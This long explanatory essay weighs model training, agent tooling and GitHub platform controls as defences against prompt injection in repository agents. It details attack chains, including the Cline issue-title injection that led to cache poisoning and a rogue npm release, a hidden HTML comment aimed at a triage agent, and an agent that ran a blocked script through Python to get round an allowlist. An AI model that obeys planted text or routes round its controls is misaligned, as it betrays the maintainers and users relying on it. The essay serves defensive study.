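# Where to enforce trust boundaries for AI agents that read untrusted repository content: the model, the tooling or the platform

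## How agents come to read text from strangers

GitHub is a website that hosts software projects and the discussion around them. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. In a public repository, anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an issue, comment on other people's posts, or propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. The maintainers, who control the repository, decide which changes to merge. Reading all of this takes time, so many projects now give part of the work to an AI agent, which is a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps using tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or web requests.

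The agent holds project credentials, and a stranger's bug report may contain text meant to steer the agent. Some people think the model should recognise such text and decline to follow it. Others would rely on the software around the model to limit what a misled agent can do, or on the platform that hosts the code and runs the jobs to keep valuable credentials out of any job a stranger can start.

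### Who writes what the agent reads

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the agents on GitHub into four classes. Issue triage agents label and rank new issues and look for duplicates. Code review agents comment on pull requests and may approve them or ask for changes. CI agents work inside continuous integration, the automated jobs that build and test a project as its code changes. They have a shell and often the job's credentials. Coding agents write code changes, either as a cloud service that a maintainer assigns to an issue or as an assistant in a developer's editor.

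All four read untrusted content, meaning text or files that people without authority over the repository can place where the agent will read them. Any account can write an issue's title and body, and anyone who can see the repository can comment. A pull request has a title and description, and it also carries files. The contributor edits these files in a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, and asks the project to accept the changes. A reviewing agent has to read the files before a maintainer has approved and merged them. They may include an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which agents load as guidance from the project.

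Maintainers write a project's README, the page that introduces it, and visitors' agents read it. An attack through a README therefore requires maintainers willing to harm their own users. Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in issues and pull requests, which outsiders write and the project's own agents read.

An agent may read text that the maintainer doesn't see. GitHub never displays HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them. In July 2026 someone opened what looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. A hidden comment in the report told the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy a credential to a place where later steps might reveal it. Hidden attacks of this kind are rare, about one in 3.3 million items by Nakibly and Babo's count.

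Many projects have set up such agents. A project uses a workflow file to tell GitHub what to run and when, and the big AI companies supply ready-made components, called actions, that run their agents as part of a workflow. For *GitInject* (2026), Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues searched GitHub's code in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that refer to Google's Gemini CLI Action. The search counts files, so it does not show how many of these workflows a stranger can start.

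### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text, in content that an agent reads, that gets the agent to follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text instead of the operator's. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison explains that he coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor has typed, and the database has no way to separate the pasted part from the rest. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly harms the maker's reputation, whereas prompt injection harms whoever gave the agent its access.

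A language model is open to this because it processes the maintainer's prompt, the issue's title, the contents of files and the output of earlier commands as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments, not the credentials of the same name), and computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts, and training teaches a model to give some parts more weight, but this is only a tendency that no code enforces. Willison concludes that a model can't be relied on to weigh an instruction by its source. The tendency has strengthened, though. Isbarov and colleagues describe leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions in the body of a pull request.

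The same mistake occurs without any AI. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an attack on elementary-data, a Python package, in April 2026. One of the package's workflows pasted the text of comments into a shell script. An attacker wrote a comment that ran as a command, with a credential that could change the repository, and used it to publish a malicious release through the project's own release process. A programmer can fix that workflow by passing the comment to the script as a plain value, but this fix does not work for an agent whose job is to read the comment and act on its meaning.

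Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program in this position, one with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to misuse it. A stranger who opens an issue cannot read the project's credentials, but the triage agent that reads the issue may be able to, and the stranger's text could induce it to misuse that access.

An agent can leak secrets when it has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. In a public repository the code isn't secret, so the private data are mainly the credentials in the agent's environment. Issues and pull requests supply the untrusted content. The outward channel is often the agent's ordinary output. For example, a triage agent that replies to an issue publishes text anyone can read. A public comment is therefore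 enough for exfiltration, which means sending private data or credentials to someone not entitled to them.

Removing one part of the trifecta should prevent the theft, but Software Mansion's *Security*, a chapter of a guide to working with coding agents, doubts that this is often practical, because coding agents nearly always work on something private and even a link in a reply can carry data out. The trifecta also covers only theft. Software Mansion points out that an agent with nothing to steal can still do unpaid work for an attacker at its owner's expense, and Isbarov and colleagues include attacks whose only effect is to make a reviewing agent overlook a malicious change.

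### Runners, tokens and triggers

When a new issue or pull request triggers a workflow, GitHub normally runs each job, including any agent in it, on a temporary machine called a runner. It also issues each job a token that lets its holder read or change the repository, within limits that the workflow file can narrow. Maintainers can also store secrets with GitHub, such as the key to a paid model service or the credential for publishing a release, and a workflow can pass these to the job.

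Credentials are sometimes stored on a runner where few people would think to check. GitHub's standard checkout step, which copies the repository onto the machine, writes the job's token into a configuration file inside the copy, and Isbarov and colleagues found an attack that gets an agent to read out the token. Tests in simulation can miss such attacks. The team tried 69 attack routes on real runners, and 14 worked. AgentDojo, the best of the three simulators compared, rated 10 of those 14 as failures because its simulated shell has no real runner behind it and no file containing a live token.

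How much a job can access depends on its trigger, the event that starts it. Two triggers with nearly the same name treat a pull request from a fork in opposite ways.

| Trigger | Who can set it off | Whose workflow file runs | What the job receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Anyone, subject to the project's approval rules for forks | The contributor's version | A read-only token and no other secrets |
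| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | The project's own, from its default branch | A token that can read and write, plus access to secrets |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | Anyone | The project's own, from its default branch | The repository's token, plus access to secrets |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the reasoning behind the first two rows. With `pull_request`, a stranger controls the workflow file, so GitHub gives the job almost nothing worth stealing. With `pull_request_target`, only the project's own code runs, so GitHub considers it safe to give the job real credentials. It stops being safe when a maintainer adds a step that fetches and runs the stranger's code, for example to test it. GitHub calls this a "pwn request" and traces several supply-chain compromises to it. These are attacks that reach a program's users through the way the program is built or published.

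Agents push maintainers towards the riskier trigger, `pull_request_target`, because an agent needs a secret key to call its model and `pull_request` withholds secrets from forks. Isbarov and colleagues ran into this when they built their tests, and switched Google's Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that it could review pull requests from forks. Agents also weaken the condition that makes this trigger safe. GitHub's guidance is that a privileged job may inspect a stranger's code as data but must never execute it. An ordinary program can inspect text without acting on it, but an agent with a shell may read a sentence and then run a command because of it.

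GitHub tightened these defaults during 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout step that refuses the common forms of pwn request unless the maintainer overrides it. Another rule, described in GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), blocks the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless a policy expressly allows it. The rule does not cover `issues` or `issue_comment`, although Fiedler and Larson consider `issue_comment` just as risky, and triage agents typically start when somebody opens an issue.

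### Who controls the model, the tooling and the platform

A trust boundary is the point where a system checks or restricts input from a less trusted party before that input can have an effect. For a repository agent, the boundary can be in the model, the tooling or the platform, and different people control each.

The company that trained the model controls it (Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for GPT, Google for Gemini) and can train it to give less weight to instructions that arrive inside an issue. The tooling, or harness, is the software around the model, including the command-line program, the permission checks, the servers that provide tools and the sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach. It usually comes from the agent's vendor, often the company that trained the model. The platform is the code host and its automation system, here GitHub and GitHub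 Actions. It issues the credentials and holds the provenance of each piece of content, meaning the record of who wrote it and who has since approved it. The tooling and the platform can both apply deterministic controls, which are rules in ordinary code that give the same result however an attacker has manipulated the model.

The maintainer who configures the workflow owns none of these. They choose the trigger, write the prompt, list the tools the agent may use and set the token's limits, but only within the options that the vendor and GitHub provide, and they inherit the defaults for everything else. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) added rules that let administrators decide who may start workflows and which events may do so. These rules are a platform control, but they restrict only what someone configures them to restrict. Fiedler and Larson, who worked with several projects after attacks through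 dangerous triggers, insist that the maintainers were not careless, because the unsafe version of a workflow is "one line away from the safe one".

### From an issue title to an npm release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers had announced five million installs by early 2026. On February 17 of that year, somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The primary account is Cline's *Post-mortem*, by Saoud Rizwan. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had found the underlying flaw, explains the mechanism in more detail.

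On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue through Anthropic's Claude Code Action. The action lets maintainers choose which accounts without write permission may start the agent, and Cline allowed all of them. A stricter setting in the tooling would have stopped an attack at this point. A platform rule on who may start a workflow would have done the same, but GitHub didn't introduce one until half a year later. Either restriction would have defeated the workflow's purpose, which was to give outsiders a quick first answer.

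The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt next to Cline's instructions. Nothing but the model, Claude Opus 4.5, could then keep the agent from following orders in a stranger's title. Khan tested this in a copy of the repository, using a title that asked the agent to install a software package before continuing its work. The model did so in every attempt, but Khan does not say how many attempts there were.

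Installing a package runs any set-up script its author has included, so the model had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. The tooling could have prevented this by withholding the shell. Cline had given the agent a shell, file editing and web access for the task of reading and answering issues. Khan advised limiting it to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Rizwan reached much the same conclusion, writing that a shell for a model that processes untrusted input amounts to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

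An intruder who got this far would have found a token that could only read the repository and write to issues, and one secret within direct reach, the key to Anthropic's service. The token's limits worked, and nobody altered Cline's source code. But an intruder could go further through the build cache, where jobs keep downloaded components so that later jobs need not fetch them again. GitHub let every workflow on the default branch, including one that any stranger could start, read and write the same cache. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub discards old entries when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. Since November 20, 2025, it had done so immediately instead of once a day, which, as Khan explains, made it possible to crowd out the genuine entries and plant false ones within a single job.

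It was up to the platform to stop this step, and GitHub has since done so. Under a change announced in June in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that an outsider can start may read the default branch's cache but no longer write to it.

Cline's nightly release job took its components from that cache and had access to the publishing credentials. No agent ran in this job, so neither the model nor the tooling could have stopped the attack at this stage. GitHub had kept the publishing secrets from the triage job, as it should, but gave them to a trusted job that was now running planted files. Cline could have prevented this in its own configuration by building releases without the cache, as it does now. Separate credentials for nightly releases would not have helped much, because npm ties a credential to a package and Cline published its nightly and regular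 versions under the same package.

It is not certain that the real intruder got in through an issue title. Khan found odd failures in the nightly jobs between January 31 and February 3, with the marks of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and published. That is decent evidence that someone tampered with the cache, but the only evidence for how they got in is Khan's reproduction. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious path but does not claim to have confirmed it.

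The last failure was human. Khan had reported the flaw on January 1 and received no reply. When Khan went public on February 9, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page Cline checked afterward listed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen Cline credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

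At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline replaced it about eight hours later. No control on the agent could have stopped the release, because the triage workflow was already gone and the token worked from anywhere. Cline has since given up long-lived npm tokens and publishes only through GitHub Actions, which authenticates each release job separately. This platform control is partial, since an intruder inside the release job could presumably still publish from there, but they would have no token to steal and use two weeks later.

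## The case for enforcement in the model

Cline's triage workflow relied on the model to refuse a stranger's request, and in Khan's tests the model never did. The case for enforcing the boundary in the model anyway is that the tooling and the platform don't interpret the text they handle. A permission check detects that an agent is trying to install a package, but whether the agent should install it depends on what the maintainer asked for, what the issue describes and what the agent has found in the code. Only the model processes all of these together. An agent that only answers issues doesn't need to install anything, but one that repairs a broken build does, so something has to judge each package.

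Attackers have also learned to make their requests look like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The email reads like a colleague's note after a meeting about restructuring. Its list of routine tasks includes a request for an employee's name and address, with a claim that the reader's AI assistant is fully authorised to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. The assistant's mistake was to rely on the email itself to establish what its sender could authorise. A filter that looks for commands to ignore earlier instructions would find nothing to flag in the wording.

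In code review, an attack can do harm without causing any forbidden action. Judgement manipulation changes only the agent's verdict, as in the attacks on reviewing agents that Isbarov and colleagues tested. The agent still reads files and posts comments within its permissions, so a sandbox treats approval of a malicious change the same as approval of a sound one. A check outside the agent would have to review the code itself to tell them apart, which takes a person or another model.

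### Ranking the sources of instructions

Applications already send text to a model in labelled messages: a system message from the developer, messages from the user, and tool outputs such as web pages and files. In 2024, models gave these labels little weight when choosing which instructions to follow. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared these models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The paper, from OpenAI, proposed training models to rank messages by source, with the system message at the top and tool outputs at the bottom. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, and ignore or refuse one that conflicts with them.

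The team built two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The team split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the team trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and used its output as training data.

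With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became up to 63% more robust on the main tests and up to 34% more robust on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

OpenAI's newer version adds a fourth rank, for developers, between system and user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking as a procedure that starts with all possible replies and goes down the ranks. At each rank, it keeps only the replies that also satisfy that rank's instructions. If this would leave no replies, it skips the rank.

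Each training task pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether the reply complied. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the result until it has used a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message, and the program's result is the reward. A model could score well by refusing everything that mentions a password, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as failure. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, the model's average score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

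GPT-5-Mini complied with the higher-ranking instruction 84.1% of the time before this training and 94.1% after it, averaged over 16 tests. Its score on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. That collection is fixed, however, so it is an easier test than an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises after each failure against the defence. Guo and colleagues offered 127 people bounties for breaking the model with adaptive attacks. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check each reply lowered the rate to 7.1%. The retrained model at first resisted an attacker model that learned from its successes, but it failed more and more often as the attacker's training continued.

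For a repository agent, the hierarchy has a further weakness because the model depends on the tooling to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats labelling as a security requirement in its own right, because a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to any text with a privileged label. Cline's workflow put the issue's title inside its own prompt, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have given that title the same authority as the maintainers' instructions.

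Correct labels may not be enough either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports experiments on how models internally represent who is speaking. Text labeled as a user's normally also sounds like a user, but when label and style conflicted, style had more influence on that representation. A model may therefore give a stranger who writes like the maintainer some of the maintainer's authority, whatever label the tooling attaches.

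Guo and colleagues' procedure also has a gap if applied literally, because it allows any request in a tool output that no higher-priority instruction forbids. A stranger's suggestion to install a package would pass unless the maintainer had thought to prohibit installations. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this by training their model to ignore every instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools, a rule they hoped to refine. That rule would not suit a coding agent that a maintainer assigns to an issue, because the stranger's text in the issue describes the work the maintainer wants done.

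A repository may also need more ranks. Administrators, maintainers, regular contributors and strangers can all write in one discussion, which an agent may receive as a single tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which seems to be the most that anyone has trained so far.

### Marking untrusted text

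Spotlighting takes less work, since it changes only the prompt. In the simplest form that *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes, the application puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document and tells the model never to obey anything in between. A second form, datamarking, inserts a special mark throughout the document as a continual reminder of its source. Spotlighting doesn't train the model, so it relies on the model's existing tendency to follow the prompt.

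Google's Gemini team tried a defence that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the markers helped mainly by breaking the attacker's phrases into fragments that the model was less likely to read as commands, and that the team expected the defence to do poorly in some languages. The model's understanding of the warning therefore accounted for at most a minor part of the benefit. The model could still summarise the marked emails well, but code review would probably suffer because a reviewer has to read names and spacing exactly.

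Explaining the rules in a prompt also works less well than training the model to follow them. Wallace and colleagues wrote the instruction hierarchy into a system message and found this much weaker than the trained version. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) compared several kinds of defence on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, under both fixed and adaptive attacks, and found a "fundamental weakness" in those that rely on prompts or filters.

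### Separate channels with matching training

StruQ and SecAlign combine marking with training. Both use reserved delimiters to separate the instruction from the data. A filter in the application deletes these delimiters from incoming text so that an attacker can't fake the end of the data section. Both methods also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to follow the instruction and ignore any instructions in the data.

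Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, give an example. The instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describe the function's task, which is to test whether a number is prime. Into the data the researchers insert a question from another training example, about whether dinosaurs exist. The right answer is the function, and the wrong answer is the one about dinosaurs. StruQ trains only on the right answer. If x is the input and y⁺ the right answer, it minimises

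−log p(y⁺ | x),

which makes the right answer more probable. But a language model can produce an astronomical number of different answers, and making one of them more probable does little to any particular wrong one.

SecAlign therefore uses both answers. It gives each answer y a score

r(y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and β is a constant. The score shows how much more probable the answer has become. Training then minimises

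−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

where y⁻ is the wrong answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This pushes the right answer's score above the wrong one's, and the comparison with the frozen copy keeps the model from drifting too far. The average log-probability of the wrong answer fell to about −140 under StruQ and to about −300 under SecAlign.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on 208 tasks, with an injection that told the model to print a particular word. In the strongest attacks, software with full access to the model's weights searched for strings of characters that would make the injection work. These white-box attacks succeeded in 89% of cases against an undefended Mistral model and 97% against an undefended Llama 3 model. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%.

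These results did not hold up under later testing. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both methods made the models somewhat less useful and that certain attacks on StruQ still succeeded almost every time. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) introduced a white-box attack based on the models' internal workings, which succeeded in 75% of cases against the SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against that of Llama 3. SecAlign had withstood the earlier search method because that method searched badly. The white-box figures overstate the danger from a stranger on GitHub, who would rarely have the weights of the model behind a commercial agent.

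The next version of the defence, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), was meant for agents. Its training places the injected instruction at random positions in the data and uses the model's own answers as the right and wrong examples, so that training changes little else about the model. In *Heads of Security* (October 2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues tested it by training a small attacker model, with no access to the defended model's weights, to rewrite injections until they worked. Against the 70-billion-parameter model with this defence, fixed attacks achieved 5% of the attacker's goals and the best trained attacker achieved 82%. When they applied the same defensive training to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0% and 85%.

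The defence also reduced the model's accuracy in a way that the original tests had missed. When the prompt began with five worked examples, Llama 3.3 scored 56% on a set of hard exam questions, and the defended version scored 16%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on short, single exchanges taught the model habits that fail in longer ones. That would affect agents in particular, because they work almost entirely in longer exchanges.

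### Different tokens for instructions and data

Delimiters are still part of the text, so the model must keep track of which tokens are instructions and which are data as it reads. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) builds this distinction into each token. A token enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding, and in an ordinary model the word "delete" has the same embedding in a maintainer's prompt as in a stranger's comment. *ASIDE* rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). An attacker cannot type an unrotated token, because the application applies the rotation to everything that comes from outside.

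The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none containing attacks, and it learned to treat rotated tokens as material to work on. To measure this, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part, and scored the model on carrying it out only when it was in the instruction part. Across six models, the score was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for ordinary models with delimiters and the same fine-tuning. On one set of tests, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% in ordinary text and from 15.3% to 8.8% in code.

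A further experiment showed that the rotation caused the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens the same unrotated embeddings as instructions, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. These tests covered only single exchanges, though. When Shilov and colleagues tested ASIDE models as agents, the models struggled to produce usable tool calls. They completed 10% of the legitimate tasks on AgentDojo and close to none on three other agent benchmarks.

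Shilov and colleagues propose a lighter design of their own. A network's attention heads draw information from earlier tokens, and different heads do different work. The design gives each head adjustable gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down its attention to untrusted tokens. A head that helps the model follow instructions can largely block those tokens, while a head that helps it understand a document can still draw on them. In the 70-billion-parameter model, training adjusts only 46,080 numbers. The exam score stayed at 55%, and the trained attackers that had reached 82% and 85% against SecAlign reached at most 1% and 10%.

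Those low figures may make the gates look more effective than they are, because the attacker trained directly against them rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. An attack with access to the weights still succeeded in half the cases, using about three times as much computing as it needed against the undefended model.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) likewise builds the origin of each token into the network, and reports that the success rates of two white-box attacks fell from about 50% to below 2% on an eight-billion-parameter model. One of the two attacks was GCG. SecAlign had also resisted GCG almost completely, but Pandya and colleagues later found an attack that worked better against SecAlign.

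### OpenAI's position in March 2026

OpenAI trains its models on the instruction hierarchy, but it doesn't expect training to stop every attack. In the March 2026 post that reproduces the restructuring email, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu first describe how attacks have changed. Early ones could be as simple as a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models that hadn't been trained to resist such orders often obeyed. As models got better at refusing, attackers turned to social engineering, the kind of manipulation that gets a person to hand over a password or approve a payment.

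OpenAI concludes from this that "AI firewalls", which many vendors recommend, don't usually catch a fully developed attack. These classifiers sit between the agent and the outside world and sort incoming text into malicious and harmless. According to OpenAI's post, recognising such an attack amounts to recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do so. This argument favours enforcement in the model, which has the context, but the model faces the same hard problem.

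The post compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Customers will lie to this worker, and some will succeed. The company gives its staff rules, but it also caps the refunds one person can grant and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI wants the same for agents and recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have.

OpenAI decides where to put controls using source-and-sink analysis, an older technique from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Course slides from UT Austin apply this analysis to coding agents. The sources include pull requests, web pages and dependencies, and the sinks include the shell, the network and GitHub itself. Cline's triage agent directly connected a source, the issue title, to a sink,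 the shell.

The attacks OpenAI sees most often in ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send private information from a conversation to an outsider. OpenAI says most of these attacks that it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it gives no figure and cannot count attacks that nobody noticed. If the model complies, a mechanism called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to leave, and either shows it to the user for confirmation or blocks the transfer. An automated GitHub job usually has no user to ask, so only the blocking would apply there.

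The strongest point in favour of the model is OpenAI's expectation that, in the longer run, a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a person does. But OpenAI adds that relying on such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost. In the meantime, it treats training as one layer among several, and its *Understanding prompt injections* lists training alongside monitoring, sandboxes, link checks and user confirmation.

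OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams against people when it announced new defences for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure in humans, who can learn to be careful, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. Each description fits some attacks. The restructuring email might have fooled a new employee, but the near-random strings that broke StruQ would not have fooled a person, and a model with an experienced clerk's judgment would not necessarily be immune to them.

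### Tendencies and guarantees

The objection in principle is that training changes what a model tends to do without limiting what it can do. Anthropic made this objection in a May 2026 engineering article, although it trains its own models to resist injection. An agent can't leak a credential from a sandbox if the credential never enters it, whatever the cause. But if the credential is there and the model has only been trained not to reveal it, some text may still get it out.

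Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this into a theorem. They require a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how its author encoded it. They prove that a network which processes instructions and data through the same internal representations cannot guarantee this property by itself. In one step of the proof, they consider internal states that are equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text. The best possible guess at a state's source is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of state never overlap and smaller if they do. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the states that matter most, deep inside the network, overlap.

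The theorem rules out a guarantee, but not a very low failure rate. Knowing the source of a text also solves only part of the problem. In the ASIDE experiments, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer, yet some injections still worked.

People who favour enforcement in the model can accept all this and reply that employers face the same uncertainty. A company can't prove that its staff will never fall for a trick, yet it gives them authority because it needs their judgement, and it limits the damage a single mistake can do. A model's tendencies can also improve. OpenAI trains an automated attacker against its browser agent and uses each new kind of successful attack to train the next version, and Guo and colleagues suggest training attacker and defender together on a larger scale. Hard limits also have drawbacks. In the comparison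 in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, defences built into the system around the model held up better under adaptive attack, but on one of the two benchmarks they blocked much of the legitimate work.

The comparison with staff is weakest for repeated attempts. An employee who has turned down a strange request grows suspicious of the next one, but a triage agent usually starts each issue with no memory of the last, and a stranger can easily open another issue. In the bounty experiment, only about 0.4% of individual attempts on the retrained model succeeded, but the attackers averaged 52 attempts per task and succeeded on 11.7% of the tasks.

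The strongest argument for enforcement in the model is judgement manipulation, because limiting an agent's actions doesn't help against it. Yet the training methods barely address it. They teach a model to disregard instructions that arrive as data, and the tests mostly check whether the model carried out a planted command. A pull request may instead falsely claim that a security team has already audited a function. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe that claim.

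## The case for enforcement in the tooling

A triage agent will sooner or later believe something false in an issue. People who want the boundary in the tooling take this for granted and ask how much harm the agent could then do. If the tooling tightly limits the agent's access to files, programs and the network, an attacker who deceives the model gains little.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which also objects to relying on training, divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models make failure less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic therefore recommends restricting the agent's environment first and training the model second. The article is useful evidence because it describes failures in Anthropic's own products. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox makers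 document their products too thinly for users to judge how far to trust them, called the article fantastic.

### Permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on developers' own machines. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic reasoned that developers can read a command and judge it. Within weeks users were tiring of the requests, and they approved about 93% of them.

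Most requests are routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on a coding task, a research firm replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but that wouldn't explain the decline.

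Users also turn off permission prompts. In June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let Claude Code run a language interpreter such as Python. Such a rule effectively permits anything, because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts disabled.

In an automated GitHub job, the maintainer who writes the workflow or the vendor who supplies its defaults has to approve the agent's tools in advance, and this list of approved tools replaces permission prompts.

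### Command lists

Allowlists and denylists specify which commands an agent may or may not run. Both are deterministic controls, but they match a command by its text, and many ordinary programs can start other programs.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such controls. They ran six coding agents, all on the same model (GLM-5.2), on 23 tasks with misleading text planted in the files and services the agents would consult. Then they switched controls on and off one at a time. Each check tested for a particular harmful effect, such as a deleted file or data reaching the attacker's server, and the attack success rate is the share of checks that found the effect they tested for.

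| Control | Attack success with control off | Attack success with control on | Range across agents with control on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 18.3–95.0% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 0–5.0% |
| Limits on which files the agent can reach | 95.0% | 46.9% | 0–97.5% |
| Limits on network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 0–5.0% |
| Limits on external tool servers | 82.2% | 54.2% | 6.7–70.0% |

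Each control was tested on different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a control's effect depends heavily on the agent. Limits on files reduced attack success from 100% to zero in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the setting tightens a sandbox, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code.

One run shows how an allowlist can fail. The agent, Qwen Code, read planted text stating that it had to run a checking script. The allowlist blocked the script, so the agent finished its legitimate tests and then ran the script through the Python interpreter, which the list allowed. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the script, so the script was not necessary.

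### Sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret commands. The operating system applies the same limits to the agent's process and to every program that process starts, so a script faces those limits whether it runs directly or through Python. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Programs inside the sandbox can read files but can write only within the project's folder, and by default they can't use the network.

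Since the agent can do little harm there, it doesn't have to ask permission as often, and Anthropic counted 84% fewer permission prompts. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, but the reduction still matters for security if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts, which is plausible given the experiment with the testers.

A sandbox's protection also depends on who can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user can get a command exempted. Anthropic first built Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, without such a process. The whole agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and nothing inside could grant exceptions. But the product was unusable when the virtual machine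 failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept only code execution inside.

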